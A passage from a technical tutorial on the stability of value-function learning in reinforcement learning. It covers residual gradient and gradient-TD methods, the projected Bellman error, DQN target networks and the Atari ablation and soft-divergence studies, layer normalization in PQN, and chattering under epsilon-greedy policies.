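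Truncation clips estimates to the range that true values can occupy. This bounds the estimates without a penalty, but it does not make them accurate. Suppose that the learner on the original chain, where all rewards are 0, knows only that rewards lie between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, no true value can exceed 10, so the learner clips the estimates in its targets at 10. Full fitting from any positive weight then converges to θ = 5.4, where the raw estimates are 5.4 and 10.8, although both true values are 0. Clipping creates this fixed point because the targets stop moving once the estimates in them reach the limit.

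Over-parameterization, which means having at least as many weights as training examples, removes the compromise that spoils each regression on the chain. According to Wu and colleagues, Che and colleagues showed that more updates per target stabilize linear learning, but only under many assumptions about the features, the transitions and the data. Some condition on the data is necessary, because learning can diverge even when it fits every target exactly. This happens in the problem with features of opposite sign, which has one training transition and one weight. Its only target comes from s₂, which is never trained and whose estimate moves in the opposite direction to the trained state's whenever the weight changes. The star avoids this because every state that supplies a target is also in the training data.

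### Fitting a neural network to frozen targets

The linear analysis treats full fitting as a map, so each θ gives one regression result. Kang points out that for nonlinear approximators the best fit may not be unique and the regression may have several local minima. The same target weights can then lead to different new weights, depending on how the learner searches.

In the spiral example from the previous section, the targets are rotated ahead of the estimates. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the learner renews the targets only after gradient descent from the current weight has stopped. The descent stops at a nearby local minimum, about 56° further along the spiral, where the estimates are 5.7% larger. Each later round enlarges them by the same factor, so full fitting by gradient descent diverges. A search over all weights would find the best fit two turns further in, where the estimates are about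 half as large, and repeating the search with renewed targets would bring them to the correct answer. Both procedures freeze the same targets and minimize the same loss, so for a nonlinear approximator the length of the freeze alone does not determine whether learning converges.

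## The split-state example: descending a true loss instead

A target network changes how often the targets move, but each update still leaves out the effect of the weights on the target. Differentiating through the target restores the missing term, so every step descends a fixed loss. However, it is hard to find a loss whose minimum is a good estimate.

In a textbook example with three states, each episode starts in A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. With γ = 1, the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and tabular TD converges to them.

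The obvious loss is the mean squared TD error, E[δ²]. Descending it on single transitions gives the update

θ ← θ + αδ(∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)),

which is the TD update plus a term for the next state. Suppose the estimates start at the true values. A move from A to B has a TD error of +1/2, so the update raises the estimate at A and lowers the one at B. A move from A to C has a TD error of −1/2, so the update lowers A and raises C. The changes at A cancel on average, but B keeps falling and C keeps rising until the errors at the end of the episode push back equally hard. That happens at 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C. Every TD error is then +1/4 or −1/4, and the squared errors add up to 1/8 per episode. The true values give 1/4, so this loss ranks them below the wrong ones.

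The mean squared TD error in a state is the square of the expected TD error plus the variance of the target. This variance is harmless in the frozen-target loss because the learner can't change it, but a learner that differentiates through the target can lower it by making the estimates at B and C more alike.

### Two samples of the next state

Averaging the TD error in each state before squaring it removes the variance. The result is the squared Bellman error,

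Σ d(s)(E[δ | s])²,

which is 0 at the true values. In 1995 Baird proposed descending this loss, a method known as residual gradient.

The gradient of this loss in state s is proportional to the product of two averages, E[δ] and E[∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)], which both depend on the next state. Estimating both from the same transition gives the flawed update above. An unbiased step needs two independent draws of the next state, one for each average. Suppose the estimates equal the true values and the draw used for the gradients is B. The draw used for δ is B or C with equal probability, so δ is +1/2 or −1/2 and the average change in B's estimate is 0. With a single draw, δ is always +1/2 when the next state is B, so B's estimate falls.

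This requirement is the double-sampling problem. A simulator can return to A and move again, but an agent in a real environment usually sees only one continuation. If the environment is deterministic, both draws are identical, so one is enough.

### Splitting the state

The split-state example replaces A with two states, A₁ and A₂. Each episode starts in one of them with equal probability. A₁ always leads to B, and A₂ always leads to C. The two states have identical features, so they must share one estimate. Their true values are 1 and 0, and the best shared estimate is 1/2.

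TD again converges to 1/2, 1 and 0. But every transition is now deterministic, so the expected TD error in each state equals the observed one, and the squared Bellman error equals the squared TD error. Both are therefore minimized at 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4. Double sampling doesn't help, because a second draw from A₁ also leads to B.

The outcome is worse in the single-feature version of the three-state cycle, where the best fit has a weight of 3.15 and TD settles at 0. The squared Bellman error is proportional to (0.1θ)² + θ² + (1 + 0.9θ)², which is smallest at θ = −0.49, so minimizing it gives negative values even though the problem has no negative rewards.

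### What the data can determine

The two versions of the example also prove that data cannot determine the Bellman error. In both versions, a learner that sees only features and rewards observes A, then B, then a reward of 1 in half of the episodes, and A, then C, then a reward of 0 in the other half. Yet the squared Bellman error has its minimum at (1/2, 1, 0) in the original problem and at (1/2, 3/4, 1/4) in the split one, so no algorithm can find the right minimum in both versions, however much data it has. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, cite double sampling and this lack of identifiability as reasons to prefer another objective.

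The error against the true values is not observable either, but the weights that minimize it can be learned from data. With an estimate of 1/2 at A, the squared difference between estimate and return averages 1/4 in both problems. This is entirely variance in the returns in the original problem, but entirely error in the estimate in the split problem, where A₁ and A₂ have true values of 1 and 0. The variance of the returns doesn't depend on the weights, so regression on returns minimizes the value error in both problems without measuring it.

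The projected Bellman error avoids the problem by counting only the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent. Let δ̄(s) be the expected TD error in state s, and fit it by least squares with the same linear features, so that φ(s)ᵀh ≈ δ̄(s). The best coefficients satisfy M_w h = ΦᵀDδ̄, where M_w = ΦᵀDΦ as before. The right-hand side is the average TD update, b − Aθ, so

h = M_w⁻¹(b − Aθ).

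The loss is the mean square of the fitted part, hᵀM_w h, which gives

PBE(θ) = (b − Aθ)ᵀM_w⁻¹(b − Aθ).

Everything in this formula is an average over observed features and rewards, with importance sampling ratios if the data are off-policy. In the split problem at (1/2, 1, 0), the Bellman errors are +1/2 at A₁ and −1/2 at A₂. The two states have the same features, so the fit averages these errors to 0, which makes the projected error 0.

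| Loss | Minimum at A, B, C in the original problem | Minimum after splitting A |
|---|---|---|
| Error against the true values | 1/2, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1, 0 |
| Squared TD error | 1/2, 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 3/4, 1/4 |
| Squared Bellman error | 1/2, 1, 0 | 1/2, 3/4, 1/4 |
| Projected Bellman error | 1/2, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1, 0 |

### A surface that TD does not descend

The projected Bellman error is quadratic in θ. Its curvature is proportional to AᵀM_w⁻¹A, which is symmetric and positive semidefinite for any data. If A is invertible, the only minimum is θ* = A⁻¹b, the TD fixed point. So a fixed loss surface with the desired minimum exists even for problems on which TD diverges.

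On the two-state chain with equal sampling and γ = 0.9, A is −0.2 and M_w is 2.5, so the projected error is 0.016θ². This parabola has its minimum at the correct answer, but TD moves θ away from it. With a step size of 0.1, each update raises the projected error by 4%.

Descending the projected error instead follows the direction

−½∇PBE(θ) = AᵀM_w⁻¹(b − Aθ) = Aᵀh.

On the chain this is −0.016θ, so the weight shrinks. With the same step size of 0.1, it halves every 433 average updates, whereas under TD it doubles every 35.

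This method shares TD's destination, including poor ones such as the weight of 0 in the single-feature cycle.

### What the second set of weights estimates

A learner cannot compute Aᵀh from a single transition. Both Aᵀ and b − Aθ contain averages over the next state, so multiplying one sample of each gives a biased result, as it did for the Bellman error. Gradient-TD methods get around this by storing a running estimate of h. It is an ordinary regression with the TD error as its label:

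h ← h + α_h(δ − φᵀh)φ.

The product φᵀh estimates the expected TD error in the current state. It draws on many earlier transitions, which replace the missing second sample.

In 2009 Sutton and colleagues derived two updates for θ from this idea. Since Aᵀ is the average of (φ − γφ′)φᵀ, where φ′ holds the features of the next state, the direct one is

θ ← θ + α(φ − γφ′)(φᵀh),

which they named GTD2. The other, TD with gradient correction (TDC), splits Aᵀh into M_w h minus the average of γφ′(φᵀh). By the definition of h, M_w h is the average TD update, for which the learner can use the observed δφ:

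θ ← θ + α[δφ − γφ′(φᵀh)].

The first part is the TD update, and the second is the term that the semi-gradient update leaves out, with the estimated TD error in place of the observed one. Both algorithms need the ratio ρ when the data are off-policy.

TDC depends on h keeping up with θ. Each change in θ changes the TD errors, so the target for h moves too. If h stays near 0, the correction vanishes and TDC behaves like TD. The standard proof therefore assumes that h learns on the faster of two timescales. On the two-state chain with small steps, TDC converges when α_h is more than 0.08 times α and diverges below that ratio, so h can learn more slowly than θ in this example.

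GTD2 is less demanding. Finding its solution amounts to minimizing over θ and maximizing over h the function

hᵀ(b − Aθ) − ½hᵀM_w h,

whose maximum over h is half the projected Bellman error. With equal small steps, the average updates shrink ‖θ − θ*‖² + ‖h‖² at a rate of 2hᵀM_w h. The distance stands still only while h is 0, and away from the fixed point the TD errors soon push h away from 0. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction*, use this argument to prove convergence with a single learning rate. It needs A to be invertible and the matrix in the place of M_w to be positive definite.

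That makes the combined distance a Lyapunov function, but not a loss. The joint update of θ and h fails the symmetry test because the update to θ depends on h through Aᵀ, while the update to h depends on θ through −A. The algorithm follows the gradient of the projected error only to the extent that h is accurate.

### Slow and sensitive learning

Descending the projected error can be slow even with a perfect h. In the three-state cycle with a table, TD shrinks an error shared by all three states at a rate of (1 − γ)/3. The projected error contains the square of the TD error, so descending it shrinks the shared error at a rate of (1 − γ)²/3. With a step size of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, TD halves this error in about 208 average updates, while exact descent takes about 2,080. At γ = 0.99, exact descent is 100 times slower than TD. Residual gradient is just as slow here, because the two losses are the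 same with a table.

A low projected error is also weak evidence of accurate values. If γ = 0.99 and every estimate on Baird's star is 2, every TD error is only −0.02. In a standard demonstration on the star, TDC brought the projected error close to 0 within 1,000 updates, while the root-mean-square error of the values was still almost 2.

Estimating h doubles the memory and computation and introduces a second step size, to which TDC is very sensitive. Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections*, found that TDC matched TD only when this step size was so small that TDC was effectively TD. But TDC needs a large second step size to guarantee convergence on problems such as Baird's star. They attribute TDC's poorer performance partly to noise in h. TD in effect uses h = 0, which is a biased estimate but has no variance.

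Ghiassian and colleagues' remedy, TDRC, adds a ridge penalty of strength η that pulls h toward 0, and it uses one step size for both sets of weights. TDRC is identical to TDC when η = 0 and close to TD when η is very large. The correct h goes to 0 as θ approaches the fixed point, so the bias from the penalty disappears there. They used η = 1 in all their experiments. TDRC matched TD where TD did well, and in control tasks with neural networks it was comparable to Q-learning or much better.

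According to *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), TDRC converges on any decision problem under some conditions on the learning rates, but the penalty η also has to be small. On the two-state chain, the settled value of h is 0.2θ/(2.5 + η), and the average update to θ is 0.2θ − 2.7h. This update moves θ toward 0 only if η is below 0.2. With the default η of 1 and a step size of 0.1, θ doubles about every 145 updates, so TDRC still diverges, though more slowly than TD.

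### Singular features and implicit steps

If A is singular, the projected error is flat in some direction and has no unique minimum. Na and Lee (2026), in *R-GTD*, address this case with an algorithm that has three sets of weights and one step size. Their closed-form solution is the minimizer of

PBE(θ) + (1/c)‖V_θ‖²,

where a larger c means a weaker penalty on the size of the estimates. The minimizer is always unique, and if A is invertible it approaches the TD fixed point as c grows.

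On the two-state chain with rewards of −0.8 and 0.2, adding a ridge penalty to TD gave weights of the wrong sign. R-GTD avoids this because it adds its penalty to a curvature that is already positive. The penalty only shrinks the correct weight of 1, to 0.39 at c = 100 and 0.86 at c = 1,000.

R-GTD's solution is unique but not always correct. At γ = 5/6, the chain's A is exactly 0. With rewards of −2/3 and 1/3, b is also 0, so every weight is a TD fixed point. The correct weight is still 1, but R-GTD returns 0. The analysis also assumes that different weights give different value functions. Baird's star violates this assumption because it has more weights than states. Chen and colleagues likewise classify the star as a singular case outside their assumptions. Their method replaces M_w with a matrix that also reflects the transitions of the data-collecting policy. It was competitive with strong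 baselines over 100 runs, but its advantage depended on the problem and the length of the run.

Another line of work changes the step size. In *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion*, Kim, Toulis and Laber (2025) compute part of each update from the weights it will produce. In TD(0), they use the new weights to estimate the current state's value and the old weights to compute the target. Solving the resulting equation gives an ordinary TD step with α replaced by α/(1 + α‖φ‖²), which adds almost no computation and prevents overshooting at states with large features.

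Taking smaller steps does not help when the updates point in the wrong direction. On the two-state chain, the implicit step shrinks the helpful updates at s₂ more than the harmful ones at s₁, so the weight grows by 2.2% per update instead of 2%. For off-policy data, Kim and colleagues therefore apply implicit steps to TDC and report much better stability and accuracy than ordinary TDC on Baird's star. For a version that projects the weights back into a ball, their error bound holds for any initial step size and shrinks as 1/n^(2/3) after n updates. Other analyses of TDC obtain a rate of 1/n, but with step sizes tuned to unknown properties of the environment.

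### Gradient TD with deep networks

For a neural network the features change during training, so a projection onto fixed features no longer defines the loss. The current approach starts from the identity x² = max over h of (2xh − h²). Applying it in every state turns the squared Bellman error into a maximum over functions h. Restricting h to the functions that a second network can represent gives a generalized projected error,

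max over h of Σ d(s)[2δ̄(s)h(s) − h(s)²].

The expected TD error now appears only to the first power, so one next state per transition is enough to estimate the objective for a given h. If h is linear in the same features as the value function, the result is the earlier quadratic. If h is unrestricted, the result is the full Bellman error. A more expressive network for h is therefore not always better. In the split-state example, if h can take different values at A₁ and A₂ but the value function cannot, the minimum moves back to 3/4 and 1/4.

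Elelimy and colleagues extended this objective to λ-returns, which average targets that bootstrap after different numbers of steps. They used it to replace the critic's update in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used actor–critic method. The new version significantly outperformed PPO in two simulated robot-control environments and roughly matched it in two others. For learning without a stored buffer of transitions, their QRC(λ) algorithm beat StreamQ, a semi-gradient method, in every MinAtar game. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the gradient correction, because the change to PPO required other substantial modifications and StreamQ has its own optimizer and initialization.

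None of these methods has displaced semi-gradient TD. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms, including DQN and PPO, still use it, and that only some recent methods use gradient TD. Their new optimizer improved learning with both types of update.

Work in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from recorded behaviour, supports a stronger break with bootstrapping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) recommends minimizing the Bellman error directly in that setting, with a correction for the bias. If the correction subtracts the target's variance as estimated from the features alone, minimizing the corrected loss gives the correct values of 1/2, 1 and 0 in the split-state example, because the subtraction also removes the difference between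 A₁ and A₂. The data can determine the resulting loss, but it is no longer the true Bellman error.

Ghiassian and colleagues write that TD and Q-learning have persisted because they are easy to use and usually perform well. The evidence of divergence came from highly contrived examples, and large systems often keep their training data close to the current policy. But they also cite experiments with large networks in which instability was more common than researchers had assumed.

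## Deep Q-networks on Atari, with and without a target network

Small examples prove that bootstrapped learning can diverge, but they don't show how often it does so in a large neural network. Deep Q-networks that play Atari 2600 video games provide much of the evidence on that question. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the DQN and trained it on seven games. The network receives the last four screens, reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each joystick action. Training repeats three steps:

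1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value or, with probability ε, a random action. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
2. The agent stores the transition in a replay memory that holds the most recent million.
3. The learner draws 32 stored transitions at random, computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for each, and takes one gradient step toward these targets.

During training, every positive reward counts as 1 and every negative reward as −1. This lets one step size work for all the games, but it prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

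The DQN combines all three ingredients of the deadly triad. It uses a neural network, bootstraps after one step, and trains off-policy, because the targets are computed for the best action while the memory holds transitions from older and more random policies. Replay makes the data more off-policy, which is a risk according to the linear theory. Mnih and colleagues used it anyway because it mixes transitions from different times, whereas consecutive screens are very similar, and lets each transition serve many updates. Replay also weakens the feedback loop between the policy and its training data. If the best action switches from left to right, new data come mostly from the right-hand side of the screen, but the memory still holds data from both sides.

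The 2013 version had no target network. The paper's loss formula holds the target weights fixed, but its algorithm computes the targets with the current weights. Mnih and colleagues nevertheless reported no divergence on any of the seven games. They cited the average predicted Q-value on a fixed set of states as a sign of stable progress, because it rose smoothly while the game scores fluctuated. A smooth rise is weak evidence of accuracy, because the estimates on the two-state chain also rise smoothly while they diverge.

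### The 2015 version and its ablation

Two years later, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended their DQN to 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* and added a target network that copies the learner's weights after every C updates. The delay keeps an update from immediately raising its own target, which they believe makes divergence much less likely. With γ = 0.99 and 50 million frames of training per game, the agent reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the games.

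They also clipped the TD error to the range from −1 to 1, so that a very distant target pushes the weights no harder than one at a distance of 1. Clipping can turn unlimited growth into a bounded error. On the two-state chain with equal sampling, γ = 0.9 and a weight of 10, the errors of +8 and −2 become +1 and −1. After multiplication by the features 1 and 2, the average push is −0.5 instead of +2, so the weight falls. It settles at 2.5, where the pushes from the two states cancel, rather than at the correct value of 0.

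Mnih and colleagues trained agents with and without replay and with and without a target network, on five games and with three learning rates, to find out what these additions contributed. Course slides by Parr (2025, *DQN and Atari Games*) and Brunskill (2019, *Lecture 6*) reproduce the scores. The last column gives the scores for a linear approximator with both replay and a target network.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Linear, with both |
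|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Replay improved scores more than the target network did in four of the five games. In Breakout, replay alone multiplied the score by about 80 and the target network alone by about 3. Adding the target network to replay raised the score by 21% to 32% in Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders, and by 81% in River Raid. In Seaquest, the target network helped more than replay, both alone and when added to the other, and it multiplied the replay agent's score by 3.5. Without either addition, the deep network did no better than the linear approximator except in Space Invaders, where it scored one point higher.

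These agents trained for only 10 million frames, and the reported score is the highest of about 40 evaluations during training. A run that peaked and then collapsed could therefore score as well as one that kept its gains. The ablation also measured scores rather than value errors, so it can't show whether the target network helped by preventing divergence.

Target networks do not help on every task. Ghiassian and colleagues added them to Q-learning on several smaller control problems, refreshing them every 4, 64 or 256 updates. Q-learning already performed well on these problems, and the target networks made it worse. When the estimates are stable without a target network, delaying the target mainly slows the spread of new information from one state to the next.

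### How often the estimates became impossible

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) measured instability directly in 336 variants of DQN. The researchers trained each variant three times on each of 57 Atari games, for a total of more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each. The variants combined four kinds of target, three return lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay memory.

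Clipped rewards make impossible estimates easy to recognize. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 in size. Van Hasselt and colleagues used the term "soft divergence" for runs in which the largest absolute Q-value exceeded 100. This test misses many errors, because achievable values are usually much smaller. In the two training curves of predicted values that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, the average stayed below about 11, so an estimate several times too large could still pass.

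The four kinds of target separate two possible causes of instability. One is bootstrapping from the network being trained. The other is overestimation, which occurs because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random, the larger estimate averages +0.5. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another.

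- Ordinary Q-learning, which both chooses and evaluates the next action with the current network, soft-diverged in 61% of runs.
- Inverse double Q-learning, which chooses with the frozen copy and evaluates with the current network, soft-diverged in 33%.
- Double Q-learning, which chooses with the current network and evaluates with the frozen copy, soft-diverged in about 10%.

Target Q-learning, which like the 2015 DQN uses the frozen copy to both select and evaluate actions, was also among the most stable. Reducing overestimation therefore helped even when the network that evaluated actions kept changing, and freezing that network helped further. The learner updated the frozen copy every 2,500 agent steps and took one gradient step every four agent steps, so the copy stayed fixed for 625 gradient steps at a time.

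These percentages pool every other setting, including some chosen to provoke trouble, so they aren't failure rates for a standard DQN. The effects of the individual settings are more informative:

- **Return length.** With one-step targets, 94% of ordinary Q-learning runs soft-diverged. With ten-step targets, 21% did. A ten-step target multiplies an error in the bootstrapped estimate by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, instead of 0.99.
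- **Prioritization.** Prioritized replay samples transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the training data further from the policy's own. Going from uniform sampling to the strongest prioritization raised the rate from 52% to 77% for ordinary Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Leaving out the importance sampling correction added up to 10 percentage points.
- **Network size.** Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. For ordinary Q-learning the rate instead rose from 53% with the small network to 67% with a larger one. Double Q-learning stayed near 10% at every size.

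Runs with impossible values usually scored poorly, but some ordinary Q-learning runs reached values around 1,000 and still played reasonably well. The agent chooses actions by the ranking of their Q-values, which can stay correct even when all the values are too high. Larger networks also scored better, even though they had a higher rate of soft divergence.

The best-scoring configuration used ten-step returns, a large network, uniform replay and ordinary Q-learning targets, so it had no target network. A target network helped on average across the settings, but the longer return made it unnecessary in this configuration.

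### Growth that reverses

No run in the study produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. Estimates often grew past a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern on the two-state chain by adding a second weight, u. The estimates are then w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and the learner trains both weights.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the chain never ends, training samples both states equally, and w starts at 10 and u at 0. With a step size of 0.01, the estimates rise from 10 and 20 to about 39 and 49 within some 30 average updates. They then shrink toward 0 and halve about every 280 updates. The growth stops because u rises to about 3, which changes the effective features from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5. With the original features, A is −0.2. With the new ones it is

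A = ½[4² + 5² − 0.9(4 × 5 + 5 × 5)] = 0.25.

The extra weight lets the learner change the ratio between the two estimates, and the same errors that increase the estimates also move u toward values where learning is stable. A deep network can change its features far more freely, so a similar recovery is plausible, although the Atari runs don't prove that it happens this way.

The optimizer may also partly explain the absence of unbounded growth. The study used Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a weight moves by roughly the step size of 0.0001 or less per update, however large the errors are. Over the roughly 1.2 million updates in a run, a weight could move only about 120. In the linear examples, by contrast, each step grows in proportion to the weight. The result therefore doesn't show that a deep network would be stable under plain gradient steps.

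The counterexamples show that value estimates can grow without limit. This did not happen in any of the Atari runs, but one-step Q-learning without a target network usually produced estimates that temporarily rose to impossible values. This is consistent with the 2013 report of no divergence, because Mnih and colleagues tracked an average over a fixed set of states, which would not show a brief rise in other states.

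### Replacing the frozen copy with normalization

A target network slows learning because its estimates are out of date. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with layer normalization, which rescales a hidden layer's values for each input so that they have mean 0 and a fixed spread. Earlier experiments had suggested that normalization can stabilize TD without a target network, and Gallici and colleagues set out to explain why.

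They start from the same matrix of derivatives as the earlier analysis of nonlinear TD. This matrix is the sum of an off-policy term and a curvature term, and they prove convergence when it is negative definite at every setting of the weights.

Consider moving the weights in some direction v of length 1. Let a be the resulting rate of change of the estimate at the current state and b the rate at the next state. The off-policy term is the average of

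γab − a².

On-policy data keep this average negative, but with other data b can be much larger than a, as at s₁ in the two-state chain.

Normalization limits b. Suppose that the last hidden layer, after normalization, gives a vector h of length at most 1, and that the estimate is wᵀh. If v changes only the output weights w, then b is vᵀh(s′), whose size is at most 1. For a given b, the expression γab − a² is largest at a = γb/2, so

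γab − a² ≤ γ²b²/4 ≤ γ²/4.

A weight penalty of strength η subtracts η from this term, so any η above γ²/4 (about 0.245 at γ = 0.99) makes it negative whatever the training data. The remaining effects come from the hidden weights and the curvature. If the weights stay bounded and the values before normalization stay sufficiently spread out, these effects shrink as the layer gets wider, because normalization divides a vector of fixed length among more units.

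Baird's star shows why the argument depends on the penalty. All seven of its feature vectors have the same mean and length. If the learner normalizes them to mean 0 and length 1, the average updates still diverge at γ = 0.99 without a penalty of about 0.07. Gallici and colleagues report that their regularized method converges on the star where versions without regularization fail. However, the star is an easy test for a penalty because all the true values are 0, so pulling the weights toward 0 leads to the correct answer. When the true values are not all 0, a penalty shifts the fixed point.

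Their convergence theorem also assumes shrinking step sizes, bounded weights and, like the mean-field theorem, a fixed distribution of training data, which a game-playing agent doesn't have.

### What PQN changes

The resulting agent, a parallelised Q-network (PQN), plays many copies of a game at once and trains on the new transitions immediately. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) describes PQN as a simplified form of online Q-learning that differs from the DQN by using λ-returns instead of one-step targets, applying layer normalization before the activations, and having no replay memory or target network.

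Gallici and colleagues found PQN competitive on Atari with Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. It was also competitive with a recurrent version of PPO on Craftax, an open-ended survival game, and with the multi-agent method QMix on Smax, a set of team combat tasks. They report that PQN can be up to 50 times faster than a traditional DQN without needing more experience.

Most of that speed can't come from dropping the target network. A graphics processor can run both the game and the learner, but a large replay memory takes up too much of its storage. Removing the memory makes it practical to keep the whole training loop on one processor. Running many games in parallel also partly replaces the memory, because a batch drawn from different games is less repetitive than consecutive screens from a single game. This is why PQN can learn without replay, unlike the 2015 agents.

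Besides adding normalization, PQN therefore weakens two parts of the triad, because λ-returns rely less on bootstrapping and fresh data stay closer to the current policy than a memory of the last million transitions. The headline results compare complete agents, so they show that this combination doesn't need a target network, but not that normalization alone can replace one in an ordinary DQN.

### Pulling the network toward its copy

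Other methods keep a delayed copy but use it differently. Functional regularization (*Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, 2022) computes the targets with the current network and adds a penalty when the estimates move away from the copy's. New information then enters the targets immediately, while a separate setting, κ, controls how fast the estimates can change.

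Asadi, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach in *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network*. Their agents still compute targets with the frozen copy, but each update also pulls the current network toward that copy, which makes learning more robust to noisy updates. The agents, DQN Pro and Rainbow Pro, performed significantly better on Atari than DQN and Rainbow.

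Like slow averaging, penalties for moving away from the copy prevent an overshoot in the linear examples but can't stop the divergence on the two-state chain. In the problem with features 1 and −3, fully fitting the frozen targets multiplies the weight by −2.7 per round. A quadratic pull on the weights with strength 1, as in DQN Pro, changes this factor to −0.85, and functional regularization with κ = 1 changes it to 0.21, so the weight shrinks in both cases. On the two-state chain, the factor is 1.08 without a penalty, 1.06 with the pull on the weights and 1.09 with functional regularization, so learning diverges in all three cases.

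In 2024, Asadi and others proposed training the target network to give the same outputs as the current network, instead of copying the current network's weights. With linearly independent features and enough data, equal outputs imply equal weights, so the method matters only for approximators such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can represent the same function. Its purpose also differs from that of functional regularization, which restrains the current network rather than training the target network.

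### Current practice

Target networks are now optional in deep value-based agents, but they remain common. *Hadamax Encoding* builds on PQN and so has no target network. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) instead started from DQN and implicit quantile networks, a DQN variant that learns the distribution of returns. They added a layer that shares value across the actions in a state and left the learning algorithms unchanged. Aggregate performance over 57 Atari games improved, and overestimation fell dramatically. This suggests that changing how the network represents values can also reduce some of the instability that researchers treat with a target network.

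According to Parr, PPO was the most popular method outside this family in late 2025. PPO has a bootstrapped critic but usually no separate target network. Standard implementations compute the critic's targets once for each batch of new data and reuse them for several passes, so the targets stay fixed during those passes.

Researchers are still working out how to schedule and use a frozen copy. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) studies when to renew the copy, and *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines which updates survive the next renewal. An update toward the frozen target will probably last if it also moves the estimate toward the current network's target. If it moves the estimate away from that target, the next renewal will likely undo it.

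To support this, the paper tracks DQNs on four MinAtar games between renewals of the frozen copy. In 97.8% of snapshots, the current network's weights were closer to the next frozen copy than the existing copy's weights were, by about a third on average. Undirected drift would produce nearly the same figures. In a space with many dimensions, a random walk's distance to its endpoint shrinks with the square root of the remaining time, so it averages two-thirds of the initial distance over the interval. The measurement therefore supports using the current network to predict the next targets, but it doesn't show that those targets will be more accurate.

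## A choice between two actions: when the policy moves with the estimate

Most of the convergence results so far assume that the training data come from a fixed distribution. When an agent is learning to act, its estimates also determine its actions, so each update can change the data distribution as well as the target.

A problem with one state and two actions isolates the effect of data that changes with the policy. Both actions give a reward of 0 and γ is 0, so every target is 0 and there is no bootstrapping. A single weight w sets both estimates, w for the first action and 2 − w for the second. The agent takes the greedy action, the one with the higher estimate, 95% of the time. It updates w using only the estimate of the action it takes.

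When w is above 1, the first action is greedy. Its updates push the weight by −w, and the occasional updates for the second action push it by 2 − w. The average push is

−0.95w + 0.05(2 − w) = 0.1 − w,

so the weight heads for 0.1. Below 1 the second action is greedy, the average push is 1.9 − w, and the weight heads for 1.9. It can reach neither value, because it has to cross 1 on the way and the push then reverses. With a step size of 0.1, the average updates end up alternating between 1.047 and 0.953. If the step size shrinks over time, the weight converges to 1, where both estimates are 1 although both actions are worth 0. The greedy action keeps switching.

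If the agent took the first action 95% of the time regardless of its estimates, the weight would settle at 0.1 and the estimate for that action would be nearly right. The error of 1 arises because an accurate estimate for either action makes the other action greedy.

With a single weight, the average update still has a loss surface,

L(w) = ½(|w − 1| + 0.9)².

Its minimum is at w = 1, a corner where the slope jumps from −0.9 to +0.9. The average update is therefore never 0, so learning has no TD fixed point even though the weight converges.

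The switching can also reduce reward. Suppose the first action gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 0. The weight still stays near 1, where the first action's updates now push it by −0.5 and the second action's by +1. These pushes cancel when the agent takes the first action two-thirds of the time. Its average reward is then 0.33 per step, compared with 0.475 if the first action were always greedy.

### Chattering

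This endless switching is called chattering. Geoffrey Gordon described it in 1996 for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. Gopalan and Thoppe restate his example in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (2022). The agent makes one choice, at the start. The first action leads through an intermediate state to a reward of 2, and the second leads through a different intermediate state to a reward of 1. The two intermediate states share one estimate.

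Both actions bootstrap from that shared estimate, so their values end up equal under any fixed policy that tries both. If the agent takes the greedy action 90% of the time, the common value is 1.9 when the better action is greedy and 1.1 when the worse one is. The greedy action is updated more often, so its value follows the shared estimate more quickly. Whenever the shared estimate is below both action values, the greedy action's value falls faster and soon drops below the other's. The random mix of rewards keeps moving the shared estimate, and both the policy and the estimates chatter.

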